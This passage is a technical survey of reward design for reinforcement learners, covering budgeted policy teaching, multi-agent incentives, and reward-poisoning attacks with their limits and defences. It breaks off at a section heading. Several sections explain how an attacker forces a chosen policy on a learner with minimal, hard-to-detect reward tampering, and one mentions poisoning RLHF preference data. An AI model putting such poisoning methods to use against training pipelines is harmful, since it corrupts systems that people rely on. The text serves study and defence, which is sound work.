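To change a learner's best policy, a designer has to add rewards that don't cancel along a path, and if those rewards are bonuses, somebody has to pay for them. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1970s as principal-agent problems, in which a principal (here the designer) depends on the decisions of an agent (the learner) whose interests differ. Ben-Porat and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that offers drivers coupons to try less-used roads or pass an advertiser's shop. The app could send drivers almost anywhere if it had unlimited coupons, but with a small budget it has to work out which changes of route it can afford and which of those is worth most.

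### Paying a learner whose rewards are unknown

In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) studied policy teaching, in which a designer wants a learner to follow a particular target policy. The designer adds a bonus Δ to the learner's reward R in each state, and the learner maximises R + Δ. Bonuses can't be negative, and their discounted total under the target policy can't exceed a fixed limit.

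If the designer knows R, a linear program finds the cheapest bonuses. This is an optimisation problem in which the cost and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so computers solve it quickly. The constraints require the target policy to beat every alternative action a by the margin ε in every state:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ ε.

P_π and P_a list the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the target policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹(R + Δ) gives the value of each state when the learner follows the target policy. The left-hand side is therefore how much higher the next state's value is, on average, after the target action than after action a.

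The designer usually doesn't know R. Watching the learner shows what it prefers but not how strongly, and the bonus needed to change its choice depends on the strength of that preference. As Zhang and Parkes point out, a five-dollar discount will not change anyone's choice of car.

In their method, the designer learns about the learner's reward function by offering bonuses. The designer guesses a reward function that fits everything the learner has done so far, then offers bonuses that would lead the learner to adopt the target policy if the guess were right. If the learner adopts that policy, the designer stops. If it does something else, that behaviour must be the best policy under R + Δ, which rules out the guess and many other reward functions.

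Suppose the designer wants a learner to take the longer of two routes and knows only that the reward gap between them is between 0 and 16. The designer offers a bonus of 8 and the learner stays on the short route, so the gap is at least 8. The designer then offers 12 and the learner switches, so the gap is at most 12. The designer can stop there without knowing the exact gap, but if it is 9, the bonus will be 3 larger than necessary on every trip.

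In a larger task the unknown is a list of numbers, one for each state, and the possible lists fill a region with as many dimensions as there are states. Zhang and Parkes proved that if every guess is the region's centre of mass, each failed offer removes at least 1/e (about 37%) of what remains. The number of offers is then at most |S| log_b(R_max/δ), where |S| is the number of states, R_max is the largest possible reward, b is about 1.58, and δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ). For 100 states, rewards of up to 1, a margin ε of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1,130 offers.

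The number was far smaller in simulations, where an advertiser trying to get a publisher to arrange a website's links in a certain way needed about 10 rounds on average, in tasks with up to 100 states. The simulations replaced the centre of mass with a faster rule, which chose the guess and the bonuses to satisfy all the constraints by the widest possible margin. A wide margin also makes a failure more informative, because the failure then rules out every reward function close to the guess.

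The method assumes that the learner responds to each offer without thinking about the next one. A learner that looked ahead could do better by refusing 12 in the example above, which would bring an offer of 14. Zhang and Parkes accept that such a learner may misrepresent its preferences, but report that a simple teaching rule still works if the learner is patient enough. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) analyses teaching a strategic learner as a game, and extends the method to designers who see only part of the learner's behaviour or care about only part of its policy.

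### Four paths and a budget

A designer may have no particular policy in mind, but receive its own rewards depending on what the learner does. It then has to choose a target policy as well as the bonuses. Ben-Porat and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that moves left or right twice in a deterministic environment. Each move gives one reward to the learner and another to the designer.

| Path | Learner's base reward | Designer's return |
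|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Left, left | 5 + 2 = 7 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Right, left | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Right, right | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Without a bonus, the learner goes left and then right, and the designer gets 2. A bonus of 1 on the second move of the left-left path raises the learner's total for that path to 8, which ties with the left-right path. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the learner breaks ties in the designer's favour, so it goes left-left and the designer gets 3.5. A bonus of 2 on the right-right path also raises that path's total to 8, and the designer gets 5.

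The designer's return therefore rises in steps. It is 2 for a budget below 1, 3.5 for a budget of at least 1 but less than 2, and 5 for a budget of 2 or more.

Where the designer puts the bonus also matters. With a budget of 1, the designer gets 3.5 by putting the bonus on the left-left path, but only 3 by putting it on the first move to the right. If the designer puts it on the last move of the right-right path, that path is worth 7 to the learner, which is still less than 8, so the learner doesn't change its route.

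Nearly identical bonuses can have very different effects. With a bonus of 1.99 on the right-right path, the learner compares 7.99 with 8 and stays on its default path, leaving the designer with 2. Adding another 0.01 raises the designer's return to 5. If the designer valued that path at 5 million, the same 0.01 would raise the return by almost 5 million. Between thresholds the return doesn't change, so the usual method of adjusting the bonus slightly and seeing whether the return rises doesn't show the designer which direction to go. Ben-Porat and colleagues mention earlier work by Yu and Ho, who made the problem continuous by assuming a learner that isn't perfectly rational, much as the softmax rule turns a threshold into a slope.

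Ben-Porat and colleagues treat the budget as money set aside for bonuses and don't subtract it from the designer's return. A designer who could keep unspent money would net 2 with no bonus, 2.5 after paying 1, and 3 after paying 2, so it would still pay for the right-right path. If that path were worth 4 instead of 5, the designer would do better to pay a bonus of only 1.

### The same paths with penalties

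Ben-Porat and colleagues allow only bonuses. The penalty figures below are recalculated from their rewards and don't appear in their paper. When paths tie, the agent still takes the one the designer prefers.

To move the learner to the left-left path, the designer needs a penalty of 1 on the second move of the default path, which makes both paths worth 7 to the learner. To move it to the right-right path, worth 6, the designer has to bring every other path down to 6 or less. A penalty of 2 on the first move to the left lowers the two left-hand paths to 6 and 5, and a penalty of 1 on going left after going right lowers the remaining path to 6. These penalties total 3, but the learner incurs none of them on the right-right path.

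| Path wanted | Bonus announced and paid | Penalties announced | Penalties charged | Learner's total with the bonus | Learner's total with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Right, right | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

The right-right path needs more in penalties than in bonuses because a bonus raises one path, but penalties must lower every path that beats it. If ten separate paths each beat the target by 1, a single bonus of 1 would be enough, but the penalties would total 10. In a task without chance or repeated moves, the penalties can never total less than the bonus because they must at least close the gap between the target and the learner's default path. Bonuses are therefore better when the budget limits announced changes, and penalties are better when it limits actual payments, provided the designer has the power to impose them.

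### An efficient bonus leaves the learner no better off

The learner's total with the bonus is 8 in both rows of the table, exactly what it gets with no designer at all. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this holds generally in the tree-shaped tasks they study, as long as the designer uses the smallest bonuses that work. To make the learner take action a in state s, the designer adds

Q(s, default action) − Q(s, a),

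where both values come from the base reward and assume that the learner returns to its default behaviour afterwards. For the right-right path, the learner's first move is worth 8 if it goes left and 7 if it goes right, so the designer adds 1 for going right. After that move, left is worth 3 and right is worth 2, so it adds another 1. The two bonuses total 2, the same as a single bonus of 2 on the last move.

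The bonus exactly offsets the base reward that the learner gives up by cooperating, because if the learner came out ahead, the designer could reduce the bonus and the learner would still cooperate. This leaves the learner indifferent between cooperating and carrying on as before, so in practice the designer adds a small margin to break the tie, and the learner keeps it.

The result depends on the designer knowing R. A designer who offers 3 when 2 would be enough leaves the learner with 9. Because the learner gains from the designer's ignorance, a strategic learner might hold out for a better offer.

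The result also matters when the learner can decline the whole task. Suppose it could get 7 elsewhere. Under the penalties that enforce the right-right path, its best total is 6, so it declines. With the bonus, it gets 8 and accepts.

### Why choosing the best bonuses is hard

The formula above gives the bonuses once the designer has chosen a policy, but choosing the policy is hard. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, showed that finding the policy worth most to the designer within a limited budget is NP-hard. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

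Ben-Porat and colleagues prove the same of their model by showing that it contains the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. They build a task in which chance sends the learner to one of n equally likely junctions. At junction i, going right gives both parties 0, while going left costs the learner c_i and gives the designer v_i. The learner goes left only if the bonus for doing so is at least c_i. The budget must cover every bonus offered, even those the learner never collects, so the designer has to choose the set of junctions with the highest total value whose costs fit the budget. A fast method for choosing bonuses would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly.

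For example, take three junctions and a budget of 10:

| Junction | Bonus needed | Value to the designer | Value per unit of bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

Junction A gives the most value per unit of budget, but changing the learner's choice there leaves only 4, which isn't enough for B or C. The designer then gets 9 one time in three, or 3 on average. Changing the choices at B and C instead gives an average of 14/3, or about 4.67. A bonus below the threshold has no effect, so the designer can't rely on starting with the best value per unit and working down. That method would work if a bonus of 4 secured four-fifths of the learner's cooperation at B. With 50 junctions there are about 10^15 sets to consider. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and many knapsack problems are easy in practice.

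This construction depends on chance. In a tree where nothing is random, each policy leads to a single end point, so the designer can check the end points one at a time. Even without chance, the problem becomes hard again if different routes can pass through the same state, because there can then be far more paths than states. For example, five successive choices among ten states give 100,000 paths.

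### What the two algorithms guarantee

Ben-Porat and colleagues offer an approximate method for each of these two kinds of task. The first, called STAR, is for trees with random moves. It divides the budget into small units and works back from the end points. For each state and each amount of budget, it records the highest return the designer can get from there onwards. Where chance decides between several branches, it tries the ways of splitting the budget among them. The calculation is manageable because an efficient bonus doesn't change what any later state is worth to the learner, so the bonus needed at one state doesn't depend on the bonuses the designer places further on.

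STAR gives the designer at least the best return possible with a budget of B, but it may need a budget of B(1 + α), where the designer chooses α. Halving α makes the bound on running time eight times larger. Because returns rise in steps, even a small overrun can matter. In the three-junction example, a budget of 11 instead of 10 would be enough for both A and B, raising the total value from 14 to 16.

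The second method, DFAR, is for tasks with no randomness and a fixed number of steps, H. It also works backwards, listing the pairs of returns that the learner and the designer can get from each state. It discards a pair if another is at least as good for both parties and better for at least one. In the four-path example, it keeps (8, 2), (7, 3.5) and (6, 5), and discards (7, 3) because (7, 3.5) is better for the designer and equally good for the learner. It then picks the pair within the budget that has the highest return for the designer. Without randomness, a policy is within the budget exactly when its reward gap is at most B. With a budget of 1, the learner's base reward must be at least 7, so DFAR picks (7, 3.5).

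To keep the lists short, DFAR rounds rewards to multiples of a small number ε (here ε is the rounding unit, not the margin). If the rewards are already multiples of ε, the answer is exact. Otherwise the designer may need Hε more budget and may fall short of the best return by Hε.

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random tasks with five steps and ten actions per state. With no bonus, the designer's average return was 2.5. For these tasks, ε = 0.01 guarantees a return within 0.05 of the best, with 0.05 of extra budget. At ε = 0.2 both figures rise to 1, which is a weak guarantee when the return without a bonus is 2.5. DFAR did better than its guarantee at every ε they tried. Because real rewards are hard to obtain, they drew the learner's and the designer's rewards independently, so the tests don't show how much a budget helps when the two have directly opposed interests.

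### Several learners

Dufton and Larson's *Multiagent Policy Teaching* (2009) considers a designer who must offer the same bonuses to every learner, much as a website shows the same pages to visitors with different preferences. The learners don't affect one another, and the designer knows all their rewards. For each choice, the bonuses only have to satisfy the learner that is hardest to persuade, so the linear program doesn't grow with the number of learners.

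But a shared bonus can be expensive. If three visitors have reward gaps of 1, 2 and 5, a shared bonus must be at least 5 each, or 15 in total, while separate payments would cost 8. If the designer can spend at most 3 on each visitor, the third cannot be persuaded. Dufton and Larson suggest finding the largest group that one scheme can persuade by testing groups from the largest down.

In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026), the designer can pay each learner separately. The learners act independently, but the designer's return depends on what they do together. In one example, the first learner needs a payment of 1 to change its behaviour and the second needs 2. The designer gets 5 if only one changes and 6 if both do.

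| Payments to the two learners | Who changes | Designer's return | Return minus payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | First | 5 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | Second | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | Both | 6 | 3 |

The designer does best to pay only the first learner, because paying the second as well costs 2 and adds only 1. But a search that makes small adjustments can get stuck in any of the four rows. For instance, when the first learner is paid 0 and the second is paid 2, paying either one slightly more is wasted, and paying the second slightly less loses its cooperation. Wei and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a point that small adjustments can't improve, which may not be the best one.

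They also ran the algorithm on two simulated robots in a six-by-six grid. Each robot earned 10 at its preferred goal and 8 at either of two others, and the designer wanted both robots to end up at the others. Every run began with payments of 2 to each robot, but with different starting policies. When the robots began with their best responses to those payments, the designer finished with a return of 0.07 after costs. When they began with the behaviour the designer wanted, it finished with 8.94, paying 3.23 and 4.36. When only one robot began by heading for the goals the designer wanted, the return was 1.75. A designer using this algorithm should therefore try several starting points, including the behaviour it hopes to bring about.

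### Bonuses that reveal what a learner wants

In policy teaching, the designer learns about the learner's rewards only as a by-product of trying to change its behaviour. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead have the designer use the bonus to find out which of several known types of learner it faces.

The best bonus for identifying a learner's type differs from the best one for steering it. Suppose two types of learner both take the short route, one with a reward gap of 1 and the other with a gap of 3. A bonus above 3 on the long route moves both types and a bonus below 1 moves neither, so the designer learns nothing from either. A bonus of 2 moves only the first type, so the designer can identify the type from a single trip.

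Wei and colleagues tested the idea in a ten-by-ten grid with five types of learner, which differed in how reliably they moved, how much they valued two kinds of target, and how large a penalty they received for each step. The designer could observe them only through sensors, which missed a learner in view 5% of the time. Without bonuses, three of the types behaved much alike, and the designer identified the type correctly 29% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the algorithm placed bonuses totalling 5.26 among 20 randomly chosen cells, the designer's accuracy rose to 57%.

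The designer in this experiment knew all five types and their rewards in advance, and knew that they chose by softmax, but it was still wrong more than 40% of the time. In a simpler test with two types and no sensor errors, increasing the budget at first made the types behave more differently from each other, but the effect then levelled off.

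## Forcing one chosen policy on a learner by altering its rewards

Much of the difficulty in the previous section came from deciding which policy was worth the reward changes needed to produce it. A designer who has already chosen a policy and can raise or lower any reward has the easier job of finding the smallest change that makes the learner adopt it. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) solved this problem in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, a study of attacks. Their designer is an attacker who tampers with a learner's rewards during training and keeps the changes small to avoid detection.

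As in other work on reward poisoning, an attacker and a well-meaning teacher would do the same calculation, using the environment, the target policy, the margin and a measure of how large a change to the rewards is. Rakhsha and colleagues note that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching, the study of how to choose training material that leads a learner to a given result. In their model, the designer has to know the environment's rewards and where each action leads, but not which algorithm the learner uses.

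### Comparing the target with its nearest rivals

The learner in this model has a task with no end, such as managing a stock of goods, and it seeks the highest average reward per step, written ρ. The designer adds F to the base reward R and solves the following problem:

minimise ‖F‖ₚ, subject to ρ(target) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π,

where each ρ is calculated from R + F. The number p determines how the designer measures modification size. With p = 1 it is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. With p = 2 it is the straight-line distance used earlier, and with p = ∞ it is the largest single change.

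Written this way, the problem has far too many constraints. For example, a learner with two actions in each of 100 states has about 10³⁰ policies. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the designer only needs to compare the target with policies that differ from it in a single state, of which there are 100 in this example.

If the target policy beats every policy that differs from it in only one state, then in each state the target's action is worth more than any alternative, assuming the learner follows the target afterwards. A policy that deviates in several states loses value in each of them, so the target is the best policy overall.

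The second step shows that the margin also holds for policies that deviate from the target in more than one state. If a policy deviates in five states, switching back to the target's action in at least one of them must raise the average reward, because the target is better. The same argument applies to the four remaining deviations, and so on until only one is left. The average reward never falls along the way, and the last policy trails the target by at least ε, so the original policy must trail by at least ε too.

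Both steps require every policy to visit every state now and then. The two-route example doesn't meet this condition, because a learner on the short route never enters the cells of the long one. Its choice of action in those cells has no effect on its return, so no change to the rewards could make one choice beat the other by ε. Rakhsha and colleagues meet the condition in their simulations by sending the learner to a random state on one step in ten.

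### Penalties on everything the target avoids

If rewards can go as low as the designer likes, any target policy can be made best. The designer leaves the rewards for the target's actions alone and penalises the others. Each one-state deviation uses exactly one non-target action, so a penalty on that action affects no other comparison and the designer can calculate each penalty separately:

penalty = [ρ(deviation) − ρ(target) + ε] / μ,

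or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the reward gap plus the margin. The denominator μ is the share of its time that the deviating learner spends in the state where it deviates. The learner incurs the penalty only in that state, so if it is there a quarter of the time, a penalty of 4 lowers its average reward by 1.

Rakhsha and colleagues' main test environment is a chain of four states, numbered 0 to 3, in which the learner can go left or right. States 1 and 2 give a reward of 0.5 per step and state 3 gives −0.5. In some experiments, state 0 gives −2.5. The target policy is to go right everywhere, which keeps the learner in state 3 most of the time. The table shows the penalties for a margin of 0.1, calculated assuming that a learner that tries to move past either end stays where it is. The target policy's average reward is −0.43.

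| State where the learner goes left instead | Average reward | Share of time in that state | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.93 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.73 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.99 |
| 3 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 1.12 |

The learner's original best policy alternated between states 1 and 2, for an average reward of 0.40. It goes left in both state 2 and state 3, so it isn't in the table, and the designer never compared it with the target. The two penalties still reduce its average to −0.57, 0.14 below the target's.

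### How small the change can be

These penalties give an upper bound on the smallest change, because a designer who may also alter the rewards for the target's actions can do at least as well. Rakhsha and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If χ is the list of penalties from the formula above, then

(α/2) × ‖χ‖∞ ≤ ‖F‖ₚ ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ.

The term ‖χ‖∞ is the largest penalty on the list, and it reflects how far the target initially trails its strongest rival. The factor α measures how little the learner's current state and action affect where it goes next. It is the smallest overlap between any two state-action pairs, where overlap is the total probability that their next-state distributions share. If the next-state probabilities are the same for every state and action, α is 1. The largest reward change must then be at least half the largest penalty. The designer can achieve this minimum by raising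 the reward for the target's action by half the penalty and lowering the reward for its rival by the other half.

When α is small, an action can affect where the learner spends its time long afterwards, so small changes to the rewards along its later path can add up. In the chain, α is 0.1, and the largest single change must be at least about 0.53, which lies between the bounds of 0.1 and 1.99. The designer achieves this minimum mainly by adding 0.53 to the reward for moving right in state 3, and also subtracts the same amount from the reward for moving left in states 2 and 3.

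In their simulations, Rakhsha and colleagues varied the reward in state 0 from −5 to 5 and the margin from 0 to 1. Changing the rewards always worked, though larger margins required larger changes. Allowing changes to the target policy's rewards could make the largest change much smaller, as in the calculation above. Changing where actions lead, instead of the rewards, could not work once the margin exceeded 0.85. A nine-state navigation task showed the same pattern. With 100 states, finding the best change to the rewards took less than a second, while finding the best change to where actions lead took more than two and a half minutes.

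The extended version of this work, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues' *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), covers learners that discount future rewards and designers who can change both rewards and transitions. Changing both could require much less modification overall than changing either alone.

### A learner that is still learning

So far the learner has known the altered rewards from the start. A learner that must discover them by trial and error will take some non-target actions, and the designer's actual cost depends on how many it takes.

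Regret, the usual measure of such a learner's progress, is the total reward it has missed compared with always following the best policy. The target policy is the best one under the altered rewards, so each departure from it adds to the regret. In the chain with a margin of 0.1, a wrong action reduces the learner's altered reward by at least 0.22 in the long run. A learner with a regret of 100 can therefore have taken at most about 450 wrong actions, ignoring a fixed start-up term.

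Good learning algorithms guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If it grows like the square root of that number, it is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million. Wrong actions then make up at most 4.5% of the first 10,000 steps and at most 0.45% of the first million. The designer changes a reward only when the learner takes a wrong action, and never by more than 1.99, so the average change per step is at most 0.09 over 10,000 steps and at most 0.009 over a million. The limit on the total change still rises, from about 900 to about 9,000.

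All this depends on leaving the target's rewards alone. The smallest modification, of size 0.53, includes extra reward for going right in state 3, where a learner that follows the target spends 86% of its steps. The designer then changes the reward by an average of 0.51 per step for as long as the learner runs, or 510,000 over a million steps. In Rakhsha and colleagues' simulations with UCRL, a learning algorithm with a regret guarantee, the average change per step fell over time when the designer penalised only non-target actions, but the total change grew in proportion to time when the designer used the smallest modification.

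A larger margin can also reduce the total penalty. Doubling the margin to 0.2 raises the largest penalty in the chain from 1.99 to 2.27, but it doubles the minimum regret from each wrong action, so the same total regret allows only half as many wrong actions.

Some learners never stop exploring. In the extended study, Rakhsha and colleagues tested a Q-learner with a constant exploration rate of 0.001, and both the share of wrong actions and the average penalty per step fell and then levelled off. If such a learner picks one of two actions at random on one step in 1,000, it takes the wrong one about once in 2,000 steps, and the designer has to apply the penalty each time.

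### Penalties that respond to the learner's progress

A learner learns from a fixed penalty only when it tries the penalised action, which can take a long time if it rarely reaches the state where the penalty applies. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Xuezhou Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies a designer who can see the learner's current estimates and choose each reward accordingly. The designer may raise or lower the reward at each step by up to Δ.

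The main example is a chain of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1, reaching the goal adds a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. The designer wants the learner to move left into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost state. In that state, moving right is worth 0.385, about 0.139 more than the 0.247 for moving into the wall.

If Δ is below 0.0069, the designer cannot maintain the target policy in the long run. A change of Δ on every step forever adds up to Δ/(1 − γ), or 10Δ. Raising one action's value by that much and lowering the other's equally changes the difference between them by only 20Δ, which is less than the gap. If Δ is above 0.132, a fixed scheme is sure to work eventually. Between these values the theory gives no guarantee either way, though a limit of 0.1 was enough in experiments.

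Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the first 100,000 steps the learner spent with estimates that still favoured the wrong action. A fixed scheme with Δ = 0.2 took 9,430 steps on average. An adaptive scheme with Δ = 1 took 30.4, and a version improved by a second learning program took 13. Raising the limit Δ helped the fixed schemes only slightly, so the higher limit explains little of this difference. But the adaptive schemes do need it, since at Δ = 0.1 they were no better than the fixed ones.

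The adaptive designer first rewards the steps that lead the learner to a given state, then adds just enough reward there to change the order of the learner's estimates. Suppose the learner's estimates in the leftmost state are correct and it happens to move left. Its learning rate is 0.9, so a single bonus of a little over 0.154 lifts the estimate for moving left above 0.385. Without another bonus, the estimate would drop to about 0.26 on the next visit, so the designer has to keep adding about 0.14 every time. Zhang and colleagues' step counts don't include these repeated bonuses.

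The advantage of adapting grows with the size of the task. In chains of 3 to 12 states, the time the best fixed scheme needed grew exponentially with the chain's length, while the time the adaptive schemes needed grew linearly. The theoretical guarantee of a fast result applies when the designer cares about the learner's action in only a few states. On a ten-by-ten grid with a longer list of target actions, the hand-designed scheme needed about 1,000 steps and the improved one about 500. When the second program had to find a scheme from scratch, it never got the learner to take all the target actions, probably because it rarely came across the states that mattered.

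Zhang and colleagues' thresholds suggest that one way to protect a learner is to choose base rewards that leave a wide gap between the best action and the next best.

### When rewards have a floor

The guarantee that any policy can be forced relies on penalties of unlimited size. Many systems accept only rewards within a fixed range, such as ratings from 0 to 1. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some target policies cannot be forced within such a range if the designer does not change the target's own rewards.

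Their counterexample has two states and lasts two steps. In each state the learner can stay or switch to the other state. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching earns 1 in either state. The target policy is always to stay. Starting in the first state, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A learner that switches and then stays earns the reward for switching plus 0.6. The designer can lower the reward for switching to 0 but no further, so this learner still earns 0.6, more than the target policy.

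A floor of −0.2 would be low enough, because the rival would then earn 0.4. With the floor at 0, the designer would fail unless they added reward instead. Raising the reward for staying in the first state from 0.25 to 0.31 would bring the target to 0.62. But the learner would then collect an extra 0.12 in every episode that starts there for as long as it runs, which adds up to 1,200 over 10,000 such episodes.

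Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker who can replace the learner's actions as well as change its rewards can force the target policy with less tampering. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker carries out that policy's action instead and reports a reward of 0. For learners whose regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes, the total amount of tampering grows at about the same rate. Replacing actions without changing rewards isn't always enough to force the target policy.

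They also show that, without a floor, a designer can succeed without knowing the environment in advance. The designer estimates the rewards while watching the learner, but doesn't need to learn where the actions lead. It penalises each departure from the target policy so heavily that the departure would be worse even if the best possible rewards followed it and the worst possible rewards followed the target's action. The total cost still grows roughly like the square root of the number of episodes, but each penalty may be much larger than an informed designer would need.

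Some policies are also hard to force because the learner generalises from one action to others. Suppose a learner chooses between driving slowly, at medium speed or fast, and estimates reward as a straight line in speed. The best choice on a straight line is always at one end, so no line makes medium speed strictly better than both alternatives. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a target policy can be forced in such linear environments. The test calculates the largest margin by which the target can outperform the alternatives if its own rewards stay the same and the altered rewards stay within a size limit.

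If that margin is positive, the designer can force the target policy on any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and the total change to the rewards also grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the margin is zero or negative, at least one standard learning algorithm will resist every attack of that kind, even though nobody designed it to be robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to more complex environments by first learning a linear approximation of each. The test correctly predicted which approximations were easy or hard to attack, but its guarantee covers the approximation and not necessarily the original environment.

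### A learner that suspects tampering

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies how a learner can do well under the original rewards when it sees only the altered ones. The learner assumes that any change to the rewards was the smallest, in straight-line distance, that gave some target policy a margin of ε.

Such a change leaves evidence, because the designer stops as soon as the margin is met. After the penalties are added in the chain example, going left in state 2 and going left in state 3 both fall short of the target by exactly 0.1, while the other two deviations fall short by 0.29 and 0.49. An exact tie like this would be unlikely in unaltered rewards.

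From these ties the learner can infer that the original rewards must equal the altered rewards plus some unknown correction for each tied deviation. The correction raises rewards where the deviating learner spends more time than the target does, and lowers them where it spends less. Because the learner can't tell how large the corrections are, it considers only policies that no such correction can hurt, and picks the one that does best under the altered rewards. That policy's average reward is then at least as high under the original rewards as under the altered ones.

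Banihashem and colleagues tested this on a version of Rakhsha's chain. Under the original rewards, the best policy scored 0.34 and the target −0.42, while the defended learner scored 0.03, recovering about three-fifths of the loss. (One caption gives −0.42 as the score under the altered rewards, which contradicts the rest of the example.) In the nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, the defence also did much better than the target, as long as the learner didn't underestimate the designer's margin. There is no general guarantee of this, and in some environments certain original rewards would make the defended learner do arbitrarily worse than the target.

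This defence makes sense only for a learner that has a goal separate from the reward it receives, and so can treat R + F as evidence about R. If a designer adds penalties because the base reward leaves out some real harm, a learner that uses this defence will partly undo them too, since it cannot tell a correction from an attack.

The learner also has to guess the margin. If its upper limit for ε is too low, it trusts the altered rewards and follows the target policy. If the limit is too high and nobody has tampered with the rewards, it may abandon a policy that was the best. A designer who knows the learner's limit can choose a margin just above it, though this requires a larger change to the rewards. Random noise added after the change also weakens the defence by breaking the exact ties, but in the experiments the defended learner still did better than an undefended one. The learner could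 compensate for noise by accepting approximate ties, but then it sometimes performed worse when there was no noise.

Other designers leave no such ties. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers a designer who corrupts the reward on a random fraction of steps, sometimes using the learner's past behaviour to choose the false value. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an attacker can tamper with people's recorded preferences instead of the rewards.

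## Forbidding some actions and leaving the rest to the learner

Forcing a single policy fixes the learner's action in every state it visits, even though the designer may care about only a few of those actions. Someone who wants a robot to stay off the grass usually doesn't mind which path it takes instead, and wants it to do its job as well as it can. Banihashem and colleagues studied this problem in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*. Their designer lists the forbidden actions in each state and changes the rewards so that the learner avoids them. A policy is acceptable if it never takes a forbidden action in a state it visits.

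### What the designer minimises

The designer looks for the change F that makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖F‖₂ − λρ(π).

The first term is the size of the modification, measured as a straight-line distance. The second contains the learner's score ρ(π), its average base reward per step, weighted toward earlier steps. The learner may learn any policy whose score under R + F is within ε of the best, so all these policies must avoid the forbidden actions. If their base scores differ, the designer uses the lowest score.

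λ sets how much extra modification the designer will accept for a better score. Suppose one acceptable policy has a score of 4 and requires a change of size 5, while another has a score of 3 and requires a change of size 3. The designer prefers the policy with the lower total, which is the size of the change minus λ times the score. With λ = 1, the totals are 5 − 4 = 1 and 3 − 3 = 0, so the designer prefers the second policy. With λ = 3, they are −7 and −6, so the designer prefers the first. At λ = 0, only the size of the change matters.

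### Why even a rough answer is hard to find

When the designer only forbids some actions, a smaller change to the reward may be enough, because the designer can choose whichever acceptable policy is easiest to bring about. But finding the smallest change is much harder. A designer who forces one given policy has a manageable list of comparisons to satisfy. With two allowed actions in each of 20 states, there are about a million acceptable policies, and each would need a different change.

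Banihashem and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even when λ = 0 and an approximate answer is enough. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee that the ratio of its reward change to the smallest one that works will be much below the square root of the number of state-action pairs. That square root is 20 for a task with 100 states and four actions in each. Ben-Porat and colleagues' problem is also NP-hard, but they could approximate it closely in the tasks they studied.

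The proof turns a covering puzzle into a learning task. Given 3k items and a collection of triples, the puzzle is to decide whether some k of the triples contain every item exactly once. Each item becomes a junction with one forbidden action, and each triple becomes a later state. The allowed actions at a junction lead to the states for the triples that contain its item, and at first they all fall short of the required margin. A bonus of 1 at a triple's state corrects this at all three junctions that lead to it.

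With six junctions and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5}, bonuses at the first two triples are enough, and the change has size √2. If {3, 4, 6} replaces {4, 5, 6}, no two triples cover all six junctions.

The designer might then try adding bonuses at all three triples, or changing the rewards at the junctions. Banihashem and colleagues built the task so that both require large changes to the rewards. An extra junction has a forbidden action that leads to a random triple, so every bonus makes that action more attractive. The task also contains many copies of each junction, and the designer would have to change the rewards at every copy. A small change therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

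Banihashem and colleagues replaced the problem with a similar one, in which the designer picks one acceptable policy and makes it beat every other policy, including the other acceptable ones, by the margin. This version is also NP-hard, but it lets the designer search through policies instead of reward functions. Its best solution exceeds the original optimum by at most (ε/μ_min)√(|S||A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and μ_min is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in a state it visits. This bound can be loose. With 25 states, four actions, a margin of 0.1 and a μ_min of 5%, it is 20.

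### When actions don't affect the future

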